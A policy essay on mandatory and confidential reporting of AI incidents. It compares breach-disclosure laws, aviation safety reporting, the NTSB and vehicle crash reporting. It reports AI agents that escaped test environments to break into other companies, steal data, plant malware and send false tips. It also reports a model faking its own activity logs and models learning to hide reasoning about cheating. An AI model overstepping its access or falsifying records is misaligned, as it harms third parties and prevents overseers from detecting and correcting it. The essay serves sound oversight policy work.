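Hydari and colleagues found no evidence that a card-data breach at a retail chain reduced customers' spending. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall of about 16%. The estimate for store visits was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study covers only one chain, and because it compares breached stores with unaffected ones, it would miss customers who cut their spending equally at both. American customers also rarely pay for card fraud themselves, so a breach that exposed medical records might make them angrier. Hydari and colleagues mention another study, of a retailer with several sales channels, in which customers did spend less through the breached channel. Many of them moved to the company's other channels, and the effect faded.

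Investors react faster, but the size of the reaction varies a lot. One early study cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.6% on the day of disclosure, but the effect soon disappeared. More recent research has found large negative returns, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Disclosure* (2019) reports an extreme case, in which shares in the credit bureau Equifax fell by more than 30% after it disclosed its 2017 breach. Equifax's whole business is handling personal data, so investors had more to worry about than they would with a shop. A fall in share price shows that investors expect losses, but not that managers improve security as a result.

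Some traders seem to learn of breaches early. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) compared companies that later announced breaches with similar companies that didn't, and found unusual trading in derivatives before the announcements. *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) found two periods, starting about three and nine months before disclosure, when traders bought more put options, which gain value when a share price falls. The trading records don't show what the buyers knew. Some may have been insiders or hackers, and others may just have noticed that a company's security was poor. In one clear case, an Equifax executive sold nearly $1 million in shares about a week before the public heard about the company's breach.

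Kesari points out that such profits could even subsidise hacking, because an intruder can bet against the victim's shares before the news comes out. Confidential AI reports could create a similar opportunity if an incident involved a listed company. Anyone who had read a report would have more time to trade on it the longer the agency kept it secret.

Customers would probably punish AI developers less than they punish retailers. Home Depot's customers had lost their own card numbers and had an alternative nearby, yet most seem to have stayed. The Hugging Face breach did no harm to OpenAI's customers, so they had less reason to leave. A software company can sometimes switch models by changing a few lines of code. But there are few frontier developers, and Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, so a customer who left OpenAI over the breach could not be sure of finding a safer supplier.

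Large buyers might be more demanding than consumers. A bank or a government department can ask for an explanation before it renews a contract, and losing that contract would hurt a developer more than losing a few thousand subscribers. The consumer studies provide little evidence about such buyers. Investors could also demand incident records before they fund a private developer, which has no daily share price that could fall after an incident. Under the state laws, though, buyers and investors will see the reports only if the developer shows them.

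### Investing before a breach

Companies might improve their security to avoid sending notices, even if customers never leave. The clearest support comes from *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2024). Like the identity theft studies, it used the staggered adoption of state laws, but it followed individual companies. Companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, especially if they relied on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely than others to appoint executives with technology expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

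This may conflict less with Vaaler and Greenwood than it seems to, since their estimates also allow for a moderate fall in breaches. In both studies, it is hard to tell which companies a law affected, because state laws protect residents wherever the company is based. A company in a state without a law often had to notify customers in other states, so it is hard to find a large company that no law covered.

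Breach notices also may not frighten companies very much. Criminals broke into Home Depot with a variant of the malware used against another retailer, Target, less than a year earlier. Target's very public disclosure had not led Home Depot to protect itself in time. Romanosky and colleagues cite the company behind the discount chain TJ Maxx, which reported that a breach of over 47 million customer records cost it $178 million. A year later, its quarterly profits were up 47%.

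Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that other pressures matter more than breach notices. Estimates of what Target paid after its breach range from $248 million to $2.2 billion, and a substantial share went to banks and payment companies, which would have demanded payment whatever the notification law required. Hydari and colleagues make a similar point by comparing American and British banks in the early 1990s. American banks had to bear the losses from disputed card transactions, while British banks could blame their customers. British banks spent more on security but got worse results, because much of the spending was meant to show that they weren't at fault.

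Developers have even less to fear from reporting under AI laws than companies do under breach-disclosure laws. A company that loses millions of customer records has to write to every affected customer, set up a call centre and often pay for credit monitoring. A frontier developer in California sends four short items to a state office. That is too little work to persuade anyone to postpone a test or build a stronger isolated environment. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face breach even though California had decided that its law did not require a report, so the breach itself and the publicity must have mattered more than the reporting law.

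Mandatory reporting would prevent incidents only if a report led to something a developer wants to avoid, such as an investigation or a duty to compensate the organisation its agent harmed. But those consequences could also encourage developers to look less hard for incidents, just as a company can reduce its breach notices by looking less hard for breaches instead of improving its security.

The encryption exemption is a more useful model because it rewards a specific precaution, but it has to be narrow. The largest benefit Kesari estimated came from rules that require notice of stolen encrypted data when the thief also took the key. An AI law could allow a shorter report when independent logs prove that an agent never left its test environment. Developers would then have a reason to keep good logs, and regulators would still learn about the near miss.

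### Late and missing reports

Breach-disclosure laws work only if companies report their breaches. Under the GDPR, the best evidence of late reporting comes from individual cases. Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 for missing the 72-hour deadline, and the Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a breach 22 days late. These cases show that even large companies with legal departments miss the deadline, but they don't show how often. Both companies eventually reported, but a company that never reports will appear in breach figures only if someone else exposes the breach.

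Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required American listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. By 21 May 2026 only 29 companies had done so, about one a month across the whole stock market, according to a tracker by the law firm Debevoise that ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes. Another 50 had used Item 8.01, which is voluntary, to report incidents they had not found to be material, and most of those incidents were never found to be material later.

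Companies may have shifted to voluntary filings because of SEC guidance rather than to evade the rule. In May 2024 the SEC asked companies to use Item 1.05, the mandatory item, only for material incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 under the voluntary item and 15 under the mandatory one. The SEC also reminded companies that an incident can be material because of damage to reputation or customer relationships, or the threat of lawsuits (Debevoise, 2025). Companies may be applying that test too narrowly, but outsiders can't tell from the filings.

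More companies reported under the voluntary item than under the mandatory one, which offers some support for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. However, listed companies have a special reason to volunteer, because investors may sue them later for hiding bad news. Sending a voluntary, confidential report to a state office does not protect an AI developer from such suits.

A company that learns more about a material incident must amend its filing within four business days. But companies don't say when they learned the new information, according to *National Law Review* (2025), so outsiders often can't check whether they met the deadline. Amended AI incident reports would need to include that date for the same reason.

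As with the Philadelphia tip, much of the delay comes before any deadline starts. Vaaler and Greenwood cite an IBM estimate that companies took an average of 287 days to identify and contain a breach in 2021. Criminals copied Home Depot customers' cards for months, and the company apparently did not know until the journalist Brian Krebs revealed it.

Public records of breaches are incomplete. By mid-2021, only 19 of the 51 American jurisdictions with breach laws (the states and Washington, D.C.) published an archive of breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood searched these archives for a breach that had exposed the data of more than three million Volkswagen and Audi customers that year. Texas, Oregon and several other states had no entry for it, and Indiana's entry was a single line. Researchers could tell that entries were missing because other states had recorded the breach. If AI incident reports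 were confidential, researchers would have no other archive to check for missing entries.

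## Confidentiality, legal protection and the willingness to report

The main argument for keeping AI incident reports confidential is that public reporting defeats itself. It has four steps:

1. A candid report describes what the developer did wrong.
2. Plaintiffs, regulators and competitors can use that description against the developer.
3. Developers foresee this.
4. So they write less down, or report less.

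If that is right, a law that made every report public would soon produce few reports worth publishing. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity. It is strong on how companies change what they write down, but much weaker on whether they stop reporting.

### How lawyers shape breach reports

A report that helps other developers will usually describe a mistake, such as the gap in Anthropic's instructions that allowed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A plaintiff's lawyer would want the same information to use against the developer. But a developer can complete California's four items without admitting fault, so this concern applies mainly to reporting rules that cover causes, such as those in H.R. 9477 and the EU's Code of Practice.

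In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and work-product protection covers material that a party prepares for expected litigation. Neither protects ordinary business records. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, give the example of Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a breach in 2015. Premera tried to withhold its technology audits from 2013 and 2014, but the court treated them as ordinary business records.

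Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. AI developers may be sued more often. McGregor argues that companies don't share AI incidents because they fear being sued, and cites Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI.

In those cases, someone was hurt. When a model deceives only its own developer, nobody has damages to claim, so a written account carries little legal risk at first. The risk grows if the same fault later injures someone, because the account proves that the developer knew about it. If OpenAI had written a frank memo in May about its agents reaching the internet, the memo would have been very useful to Hugging Face in a lawsuit that August. A competitor could also quote a public report to a customer, but there is little evidence on how much developers worry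 about that.

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how companies respond to the legal risk. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the technical experts who work out how a breach happened. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half routinely told them not to write one.

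Much of the reluctance to produce written reports was recent. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced one before a 2020 court decision involving the bank Capital One, which made such reports harder to keep confidential. After the decision, by the same estimate, at least 75% did not. Another lawyer found it easier to tell plaintiffs, "I'm sorry, we don't have one." An investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

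Lawyers also edited the reports that did get written. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers kept recommendations out of reports because, if investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff can blame the next breach on the six it skipped.

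Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good than when it had been terrible, so the most instructive failures were the least likely to be recorded. Investigators said the lack of a report hurt the companies themselves, because their technical staff had nothing to consult a year later or to show managers when asking for money.

Interviews can't establish how common these practices are. The researchers took notes instead of recording, found some participants through recommendations, and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who would probably matter more at an AI developer that investigates its own models. On the other hand, the lawyers gave a not very flattering account of their own conduct. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that many of the lawyers exaggerate the risk of litigation, partly because doing so keeps them in charge of the response.

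The study is good evidence that fear makes companies write less. It is much weaker evidence that they conceal incidents, because how lawyers responded depended on which agency was asking. One lawyer always complied with the SEC because clients had to deal with it on other matters, while many saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission. A state insurance regulator usually got what it wanted because it could revoke a company's licence. Another regulator rarely received a written report but could often establish a violation without one. So a powerful agency can still get the facts, but there may be no written analysis for it to obtain.

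Fear of legal risk also had little effect on security work before a breach. Courts seldom protect routine assessments, yet most interviewees thought companies did them anyway, because preventing a breach was worth the legal risk. AI developers have a similar reason to study their models' misbehaviour, since they need to understand it to fix it.

AI developers have also disclosed incidents. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute all published accounts of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. But OpenAI made its announcement after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and GovAI observes that the voluntary investigations of this and other recent incidents were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. Developers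 will evidently admit to some incidents, especially those that an outsider has already noticed, but it is unknown how many others they have kept to themselves.

### Aviation's answer

Aviation deals with the problem by treating accidents and lesser errors differently. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary, confidential reports of errors that cause no accident.

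The system followed an airline crash in 1974. The investigation found that people in aviation were not sharing information about hazards, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, began a reporting programme in 1975. NASA has run it since 1976 and has no power to punish pilots.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, but nobody is hurt, and the pilot reports the mistake to NASA within ten days. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, and the FAA may not ask who they were. NASA then analyses the report and publishes its findings for the whole industry, as the FAA's *AC 00-46E* (2011) describes.

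The FAA may still learn of the error from somebody else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then open a case and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported on time. The waiver applies only if the error was not deliberate and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the safety board, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

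The ten days start when the pilot becomes aware of the violation or "should have been aware" of it, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which applies the same policy to drones. The AI laws have no such phrase, but it would have mattered in the Philadelphia case.

By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, partly because pilots often file one to avoid a penalty. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous flying is. In the late 1970s the FAA's leadership argued that the immunity was preventing proper enforcement and tried to narrow it, but softened the proposal after the aviation community protested.

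An AI version would have to protect companies as well as individuals, and anonymity would be much harder to provide. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only about five frontier labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Readers of a report about agents that broke into a model-sharing platform would have recognized OpenAI even with its name removed. The FAA's waiver also covers only the regulator's penalties, but AI developers worry about private lawsuits too.

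The closest equivalent would be a channel that lets individual engineers report near misses to an outside body without their managers or a regulator learning their names. This might reveal problems that a company's lawyers would prefer to keep out of writing. At a small lab, however, managers might still work out who made a report if only three people could have known about the event.

### Who should receive the reports

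*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) looks for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It finds that regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which hold companies accountable. Agencies without regulatory powers usually run the systems meant for learning, and people tend to trust these agencies more because they can't punish anyone. Regulators may also have a reason not to look for incidents if the reports would make their own work look bad.

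Few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because each needs a different design. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different tools and that confusing them would make each one worse. This distinction can be valid even though developers have an interest in a confidential channel.

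Wei and Heim did not measure whether moving a system away from a regulator increases reporting, and some of their examples complicate the pattern. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Yet one study estimated that the FAA's own systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Nobody is blamed for these collisions, so people have little to fear from reporting them to the regulator.

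Voluntary reporting in AI could easily turn out as it did in rail. Developers compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and training data. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Harm from a general-purpose model can also occur in a hospital, a bank or a school, so no single industry has all the information. Wei and Heim add that close cooperation like that between the FAA and airlines helps voluntary reporting, but could let AI companies gain too much influence over their regulator.

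Mandatory reporting has a better record for serious harm. One analysis found that manufacturers, which must report by law, submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. Near misses are far more common than injuries. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems, by contrast, are usually voluntary, although they could be mandatory. They also find that researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

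The proposals in Congress could produce a similar division. Reports under H.R. 9477 would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also enforce the law, while the voluntary programme in H.R. 9333 would belong to NIST, which doesn't regulate developers. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the separation would be much weaker than the one between NASA and the FAA. A developer that told NIST about a near miss would be confiding in an agency overseen by the Secretary, who could fine the developer for failing to report the same event under H.R. 9477.

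### What the AI laws protect

| | California SB 53 | H.R. 9477 (bill) | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Identities removed |
| Use in private lawsuits | No bar in the reporting section | Barred, but the same facts from another source are usable | Outside the FAA's waiver |
| Use by regulators | No bar in the reporting section | Barred, except to enforce the reporting duty or deal with a danger | Barred in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes |
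| What the public receives | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Nothing required | Selected reports and safety findings |

California keeps incident reports from the public but gives developers little legal protection. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the text that Counsel Stack reproduces contains nothing to stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. The state can also share reports with the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Developers therefore still have a reason to say as little as possible in their reports.

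The yearly summaries, which start in 2027, may not make up for this. They must be anonymised and aggregated, and they cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If the office reviewed only one report in a year, it would struggle to say anything informative without revealing the company.

H.R. 9477, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, goes much further. As it stands, nobody in a civil or criminal case could use a report against the developer that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The developer would also keep any attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection that already applied. Officials could share the report with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but the same restrictions would still apply.

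The rule has important exceptions. Agencies could still use a report to prevent or respond to a danger, and the Secretary could use it to check whether the developer had met its reporting duty. Plaintiffs could still rely on independent evidence.

This protection is too narrow in one respect. Besides the report itself, it covers only material that a developer creates for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. If engineers write an analysis to help them repair a model, and the company later attaches it to a report, a plaintiff could probably still demand the original. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the engineers to write nothing, or have somebody prepare an analysis solely for the government and never show it to the engineers. Schwarcz and colleagues criticise existing cybersecurity laws on similar grounds, because those laws protect information when a company shares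 it but don't encourage the company to write it down in the first place.

In other respects the protection is very broad. The aviation waiver excludes accidents, crimes and recent offenders, but H.R. 9477 would protect a developer's tenth report of the same fault as fully as its first, even if people had died. The bill's supporters could reply that a fine can make a developer file a report but can't make the developer candid. A survey that Wei and Heim cite gives this some support, since 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. But the physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and a doctor's decision to report may be quite different from a company's.

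GovAI more cautiously proposes that governments pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports, together with independent investigations of serious events and checks that developers carry out repairs. A pilot could last two years and at first cover only near misses. Officials could then check whether more reports explained the cause than before the pilot, and whether they arrived sooner. If the reports were no better, the protection could lapse.

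*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an older proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends liability safe harbours in a regulatory system. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. The deposit would give companies a reason to keep reporting after the initial publicity had faded, though the companies with the most to hide could decline to join.

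### What secrecy costs

The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbour because it thinks liability for severe harm gives a developer's other duties their force. Without that liability, a developer that ignored obvious warnings might be able to report them afterwards and face few consequences. H.R. 9477 tries to avoid this by letting plaintiffs use independent evidence, but secrecy makes that exception less useful, because a company whose systems an AI agent has entered can't look for evidence of an intrusion it doesn't know about.

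Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots, points out that the FAA usually has information about an incident besides the report itself. For example, radar shows when an aircraft is at the wrong altitude. But when an AI model fakes its logs inside a developer's network, the developer may hold all the evidence. A regulator that had read the developer's report might then struggle to prove that it would have found the same facts without the report.

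Secrecy also keeps outsiders from analyzing incidents. A state office reading a confidential four-item report on the Hugging Face breach would probably not have discovered the faked logs that METR found. But METR relied on far more detail than a public notice would contain, so publishing short reports would not by itself produce such findings.

Secrecy also weakens public pressure, although the evidence on data breaches suggests that consumers seldom apply much. Product manufacturers have still acted as if publicity mattered. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep defects out of public view.

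### Publishing the headline facts

One compromise is to publish the basic facts of an incident and keep the analysis confidential. For data breaches, Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a new privilege would protect everything a company writes while responding to a breach, even if it shares the material with insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to disclose standard forensic facts that plaintiffs and regulators could use. Investigators could then write freely, and the company would still be accountable for poor security before the breach.

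The payment card industry already has part of this arrangement, because its rules can require a certified outside firm to investigate a breach of card data. After criminals stole card data from Target in 2013, the company accepted that plaintiffs could see the card-industry investigation, but a court let it withhold a separate one that its lawyers had supervised. The lawyers in the interview study thought two investigations were too expensive for most breaches, but the cost would be trivial for a frontier developer.

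For AI, the public part could include the developer's name, the type of event, and the dates when it happened, when the developer discovered it and when the authorities learned of it. It could also include whether the event affected anyone outside the company and whether the developer had fixed the problem. The confidential part would contain the root cause, the exact weakness, the staff's guesses about what they had missed and the advice they gave. Officials could delay publication while attackers could still exploit a weakness.

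In the Philadelphia case, the public entry would have named Anthropic, mentioned the false tip and given the three dates. The reason for the gap in the model's instructions could have stayed confidential. The dates alone would still have embarrassed the company, so developers would have some reason to avoid reporting. But dates are hard to soften with careful wording, and investigators can check them against the logs.

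The four items California currently requires in a report are close to the headline facts that a state could safely publish, yet California keeps them secret. It doesn't require the detailed analysis that would justify secrecy.

Because a developer that catches a problem early should not look worse than one that never checks, a government could publish only totals for near misses and name the developer only when an event causes harm or reaches somebody else's systems. Developers would then have a strong reason to call a borderline event a near miss, so an outside body would need to decide which events belong on the public list. NASA does similar screening in aviation, where it reads incident reports and sends any that involve accidents or crimes to the proper authority.

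## Finding and investigating incidents that go unreported

A duty to report covers only the incidents that somebody notices. A developer doesn't miss a reporting deadline if it doesn't know that its agent has entered another company's network. More than once in 2026, an agent did this without its developer noticing, and the public found out only because the developer later searched its own records.

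### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Hugging Face's security team caught the July break-in within two days, but other victims did not detect the incidents that affected them. The Philadelphia police system filtered out the false murder tip as spam, and the State Department learned from Anthropic about the 20 visa applications it had received.

The most serious late discoveries followed OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three break-ins at other companies, which its models had carried out months earlier after a contractor mistakenly gave the test environment internet access. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and that nobody detected either at the time. Anthropic might not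 have looked if OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to a state office.

Outsiders also found some incidents. METR discovered the faked logs in the Hugging Face case, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised actions during its own tests. But outside researchers normally depend on the material a developer gives them, and government evaluators see only the models and tasks in their own tests. The developer is often the only party that could search all the relevant records.

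Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found them. This is slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, but it fits the Anthropic cases much better. The article is advocacy, since Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, but the gap it describes is real.

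The list of known incidents is also weak evidence of which developer has had the most. Anthropic appears on it often partly because it searched its records and published the results, and a competitor that never searched would have fewer incidents listed.

### The evidence an investigator needs

Investigators need to establish why an agent acted as it did, as well as what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in handling the task itself, such as overlooking or misunderstanding a warning. The paper uses "cognitive" to describe observable mistakes, without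 assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

An investigator needs different evidence to test each explanation:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the report should include | What the developer should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent received, how it reasoned and what it did | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs and outputs for every component, with times and identifiers |
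| System documentation and access | Whether training, an update or the surrounding software made the failure likely, and whether it happens again in a rerun | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings | Training details, records of changes, a secure way to test the same version |
| Information on tools | What the agent was able to do, and whether a tool failed or misled it | Each tool's version, functions and access requirements | How the agent got access, what it tried to do, any errors |

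In the case of the visa applications, the tool records would show how the practice form failed, and the activity logs would show whether the model recognised the live form as real. The system documentation would show whether anyone had told the model to stay inside the practice environment, and whether a recent update had made it more persistent. The public description of the event is the same whether the model mistook one form for the other or recognised the real form and submitted it anyway. In the first case, the developer should label its test pages better, while in the second it has a training problem.

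Records of changes matter because developers can't always explain their own systems. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company's best explanation was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator without a list of those changes would have had little chance of reaching that explanation.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep logs for a default period, which they don't specify in days, and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also propose longer storage for agents with riskier work, such as making financial decisions. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time of storing customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules.

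Keeping logs for 30 days is too short for incidents like this year's. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip, so a log deleted after 30 days would have been gone for six weeks before anyone looked for it. That tip came from Anthropic's internal work, and the company evidently still had the records. Customers' incidents may be harder to reconstruct, because both OpenAI and Anthropic let some approved customers opt out of almost all data storage, and a later search of their activity might find nothing.

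Longer storage puts users' privacy at risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a thief could steal the archive. A sensible rule might have developers keep records of an agent's actions, such as the forms it submitted and the commands it ran, for a year or more, but delete the text of ordinary conversations much sooner.

Logs can also be misleading. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating and the models learned to hide it. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case are worse. An investigator who trusted them would have reconstructed events that didn't happen, so an agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions.

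The federal government has begun to issue guidance on investigating incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes one practice on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and another on checking and securing monitoring systems. In Hoefer's summary of the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. They should then write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

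The agencies recommend single-use computing infrastructure where possible, and mechanisms to terminate an agent's activity quickly. Both limit the damage an agent can do, but a developer that wipes the machine straight afterwards may destroy the best evidence of what happened. To preserve it, the developer would have to continuously copy the logs elsewhere while the agent is running.

All of this is voluntary, and the details are unfinished. In November, after a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST still listed monitoring and evidence collection as areas for further work. GovAI wants the law to specify which data frontier developers must preserve. That would also help enforcement, because it is easier for a regulator to check whether a log exists than whether a company looked hard enough for incidents.

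### Tracing an agent to its developer

A victim's logs may show that an automated system broke in but not whose system it was. Agent attribution means tracing an action to the system and developer responsible for it. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution. The Hugging Face breach shows why this is needed, because the victim notified the public four days before either company knew whose agents had broken in.

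One method is to have agents identify themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which websites can check. This works well for an agent that is shopping or booking a flight, but badly for one that has escaped from a test environment, because it may be using a route that adds no signature.

Developers' own records are more useful in those cases. If all of an agent's traffic goes through a monitored gateway, as the federal agencies advise, the developer can compare the times and addresses in a victim's logs with its own. The victim may not know which developer to ask, so a regulator could forward a single query to every frontier lab at once. Neither method helps much with a freely downloadable model running on a stranger's computer, because no developer has records to search.

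### Independent investigation

A developer investigating its own incident has the best access but also the strongest reason to stop early. Aviation eventually solved this problem by having an outside body investigate serious accidents. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes how a 1926 law put the US Department of Commerce in charge of both promoting and regulating the airlines. A 1935 crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting caused a political uproar, which led to an independent Air Safety Board. The present body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), began work in 1967 and has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents.

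AI policy may soon repeat the earlier arrangement. Both H.R. 9477 and the FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports.

The NTSB is independent of every federal department. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. A career investigator leads each major investigation and can examine wreckage and subpoena records. The airline and the manufacturer lend technical staff who know the aircraft, but they can't send lawyers. The board then publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. It can't fine anyone or order a repair, so the FAA decides whether to act.

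Federal law also bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts, such as flight recorder readings. This is meant to let engineers help find the cause without building the case against their company, while still allowing injured passengers to sue. It resembles the compromise of publishing an incident's basic facts and protecting the analysis.

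The National Transportation Safety Board has already investigated an AI system, in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Using the car's data, investigators found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's poor safety management. A company would be unlikely to volunteer most of these findings on a short incident form.

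GovAI proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules don't require. CSET had already called for an independent AI incident investigation agency in 2024. The FRONTIER Act would instead have licensed private organisations check developers' safety frameworks. That could prevent some incidents, but an auditor who approved a framework would have a conflict of interest in investigating its failure.

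Critics can reasonably doubt that a government body would have the expertise to investigate. Freedman and Hadfield concede that most of this expertise is inside the companies, but they argue that outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of what an investigator needs. METR's discovery of the faked logs supports their argument, but METR has no subpoena power. A small agency could hire such groups and give them legal access, although it would have to exclude anyone who had recently worked for the developer under investigation. Because the field is so small, that might rule out some of the best people.

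Cost is a weaker objection. The NTSB has about 400 staff and a budget of roughly $140 million a year, but it covers ships, trains, pipelines and highways as well as aircraft. An AI board with 30 specialists would cost $12 million a year, at $400,000 each for pay and overheads. For comparison, the search for the wreck of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, cost an estimated $40 million.

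Security is a harder problem, because an investigator might need details of unfixed software flaws or direct access to an unreleased model, and every extra copy gives a spy another target. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's premises or through specially built interfaces, and they point to the tests that the British and American governments ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its release. OpenAI cooperated with those tests, but a company might not cooperate with an investigation into its mistakes, so the agency would need the right to choose what it looks at.

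### Automated vehicles and the Cruise crash

Road vehicles offer the best test so far of mandatory reporting for an AI system. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. The order applies if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report if its software handed control to the driver just before the impact.

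NHTSA publishes the reports with the companies' names, which no AI incident law provides for. Its first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. The agency warned readers not to treat the counts as a ranking. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers heard about a crash only if a customer complained. Tesla's better crash data therefore helped make it look the most dangerous, apart from any effect of how many cars it had on the road.

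An amendment that took effect in June 2025 loosened the order. Companies now have five days, up from one, to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report some minor crashes, including driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. This reduces paperwork, but a drop in reported crashes after the change may reflect the new rule rather than safer cars.

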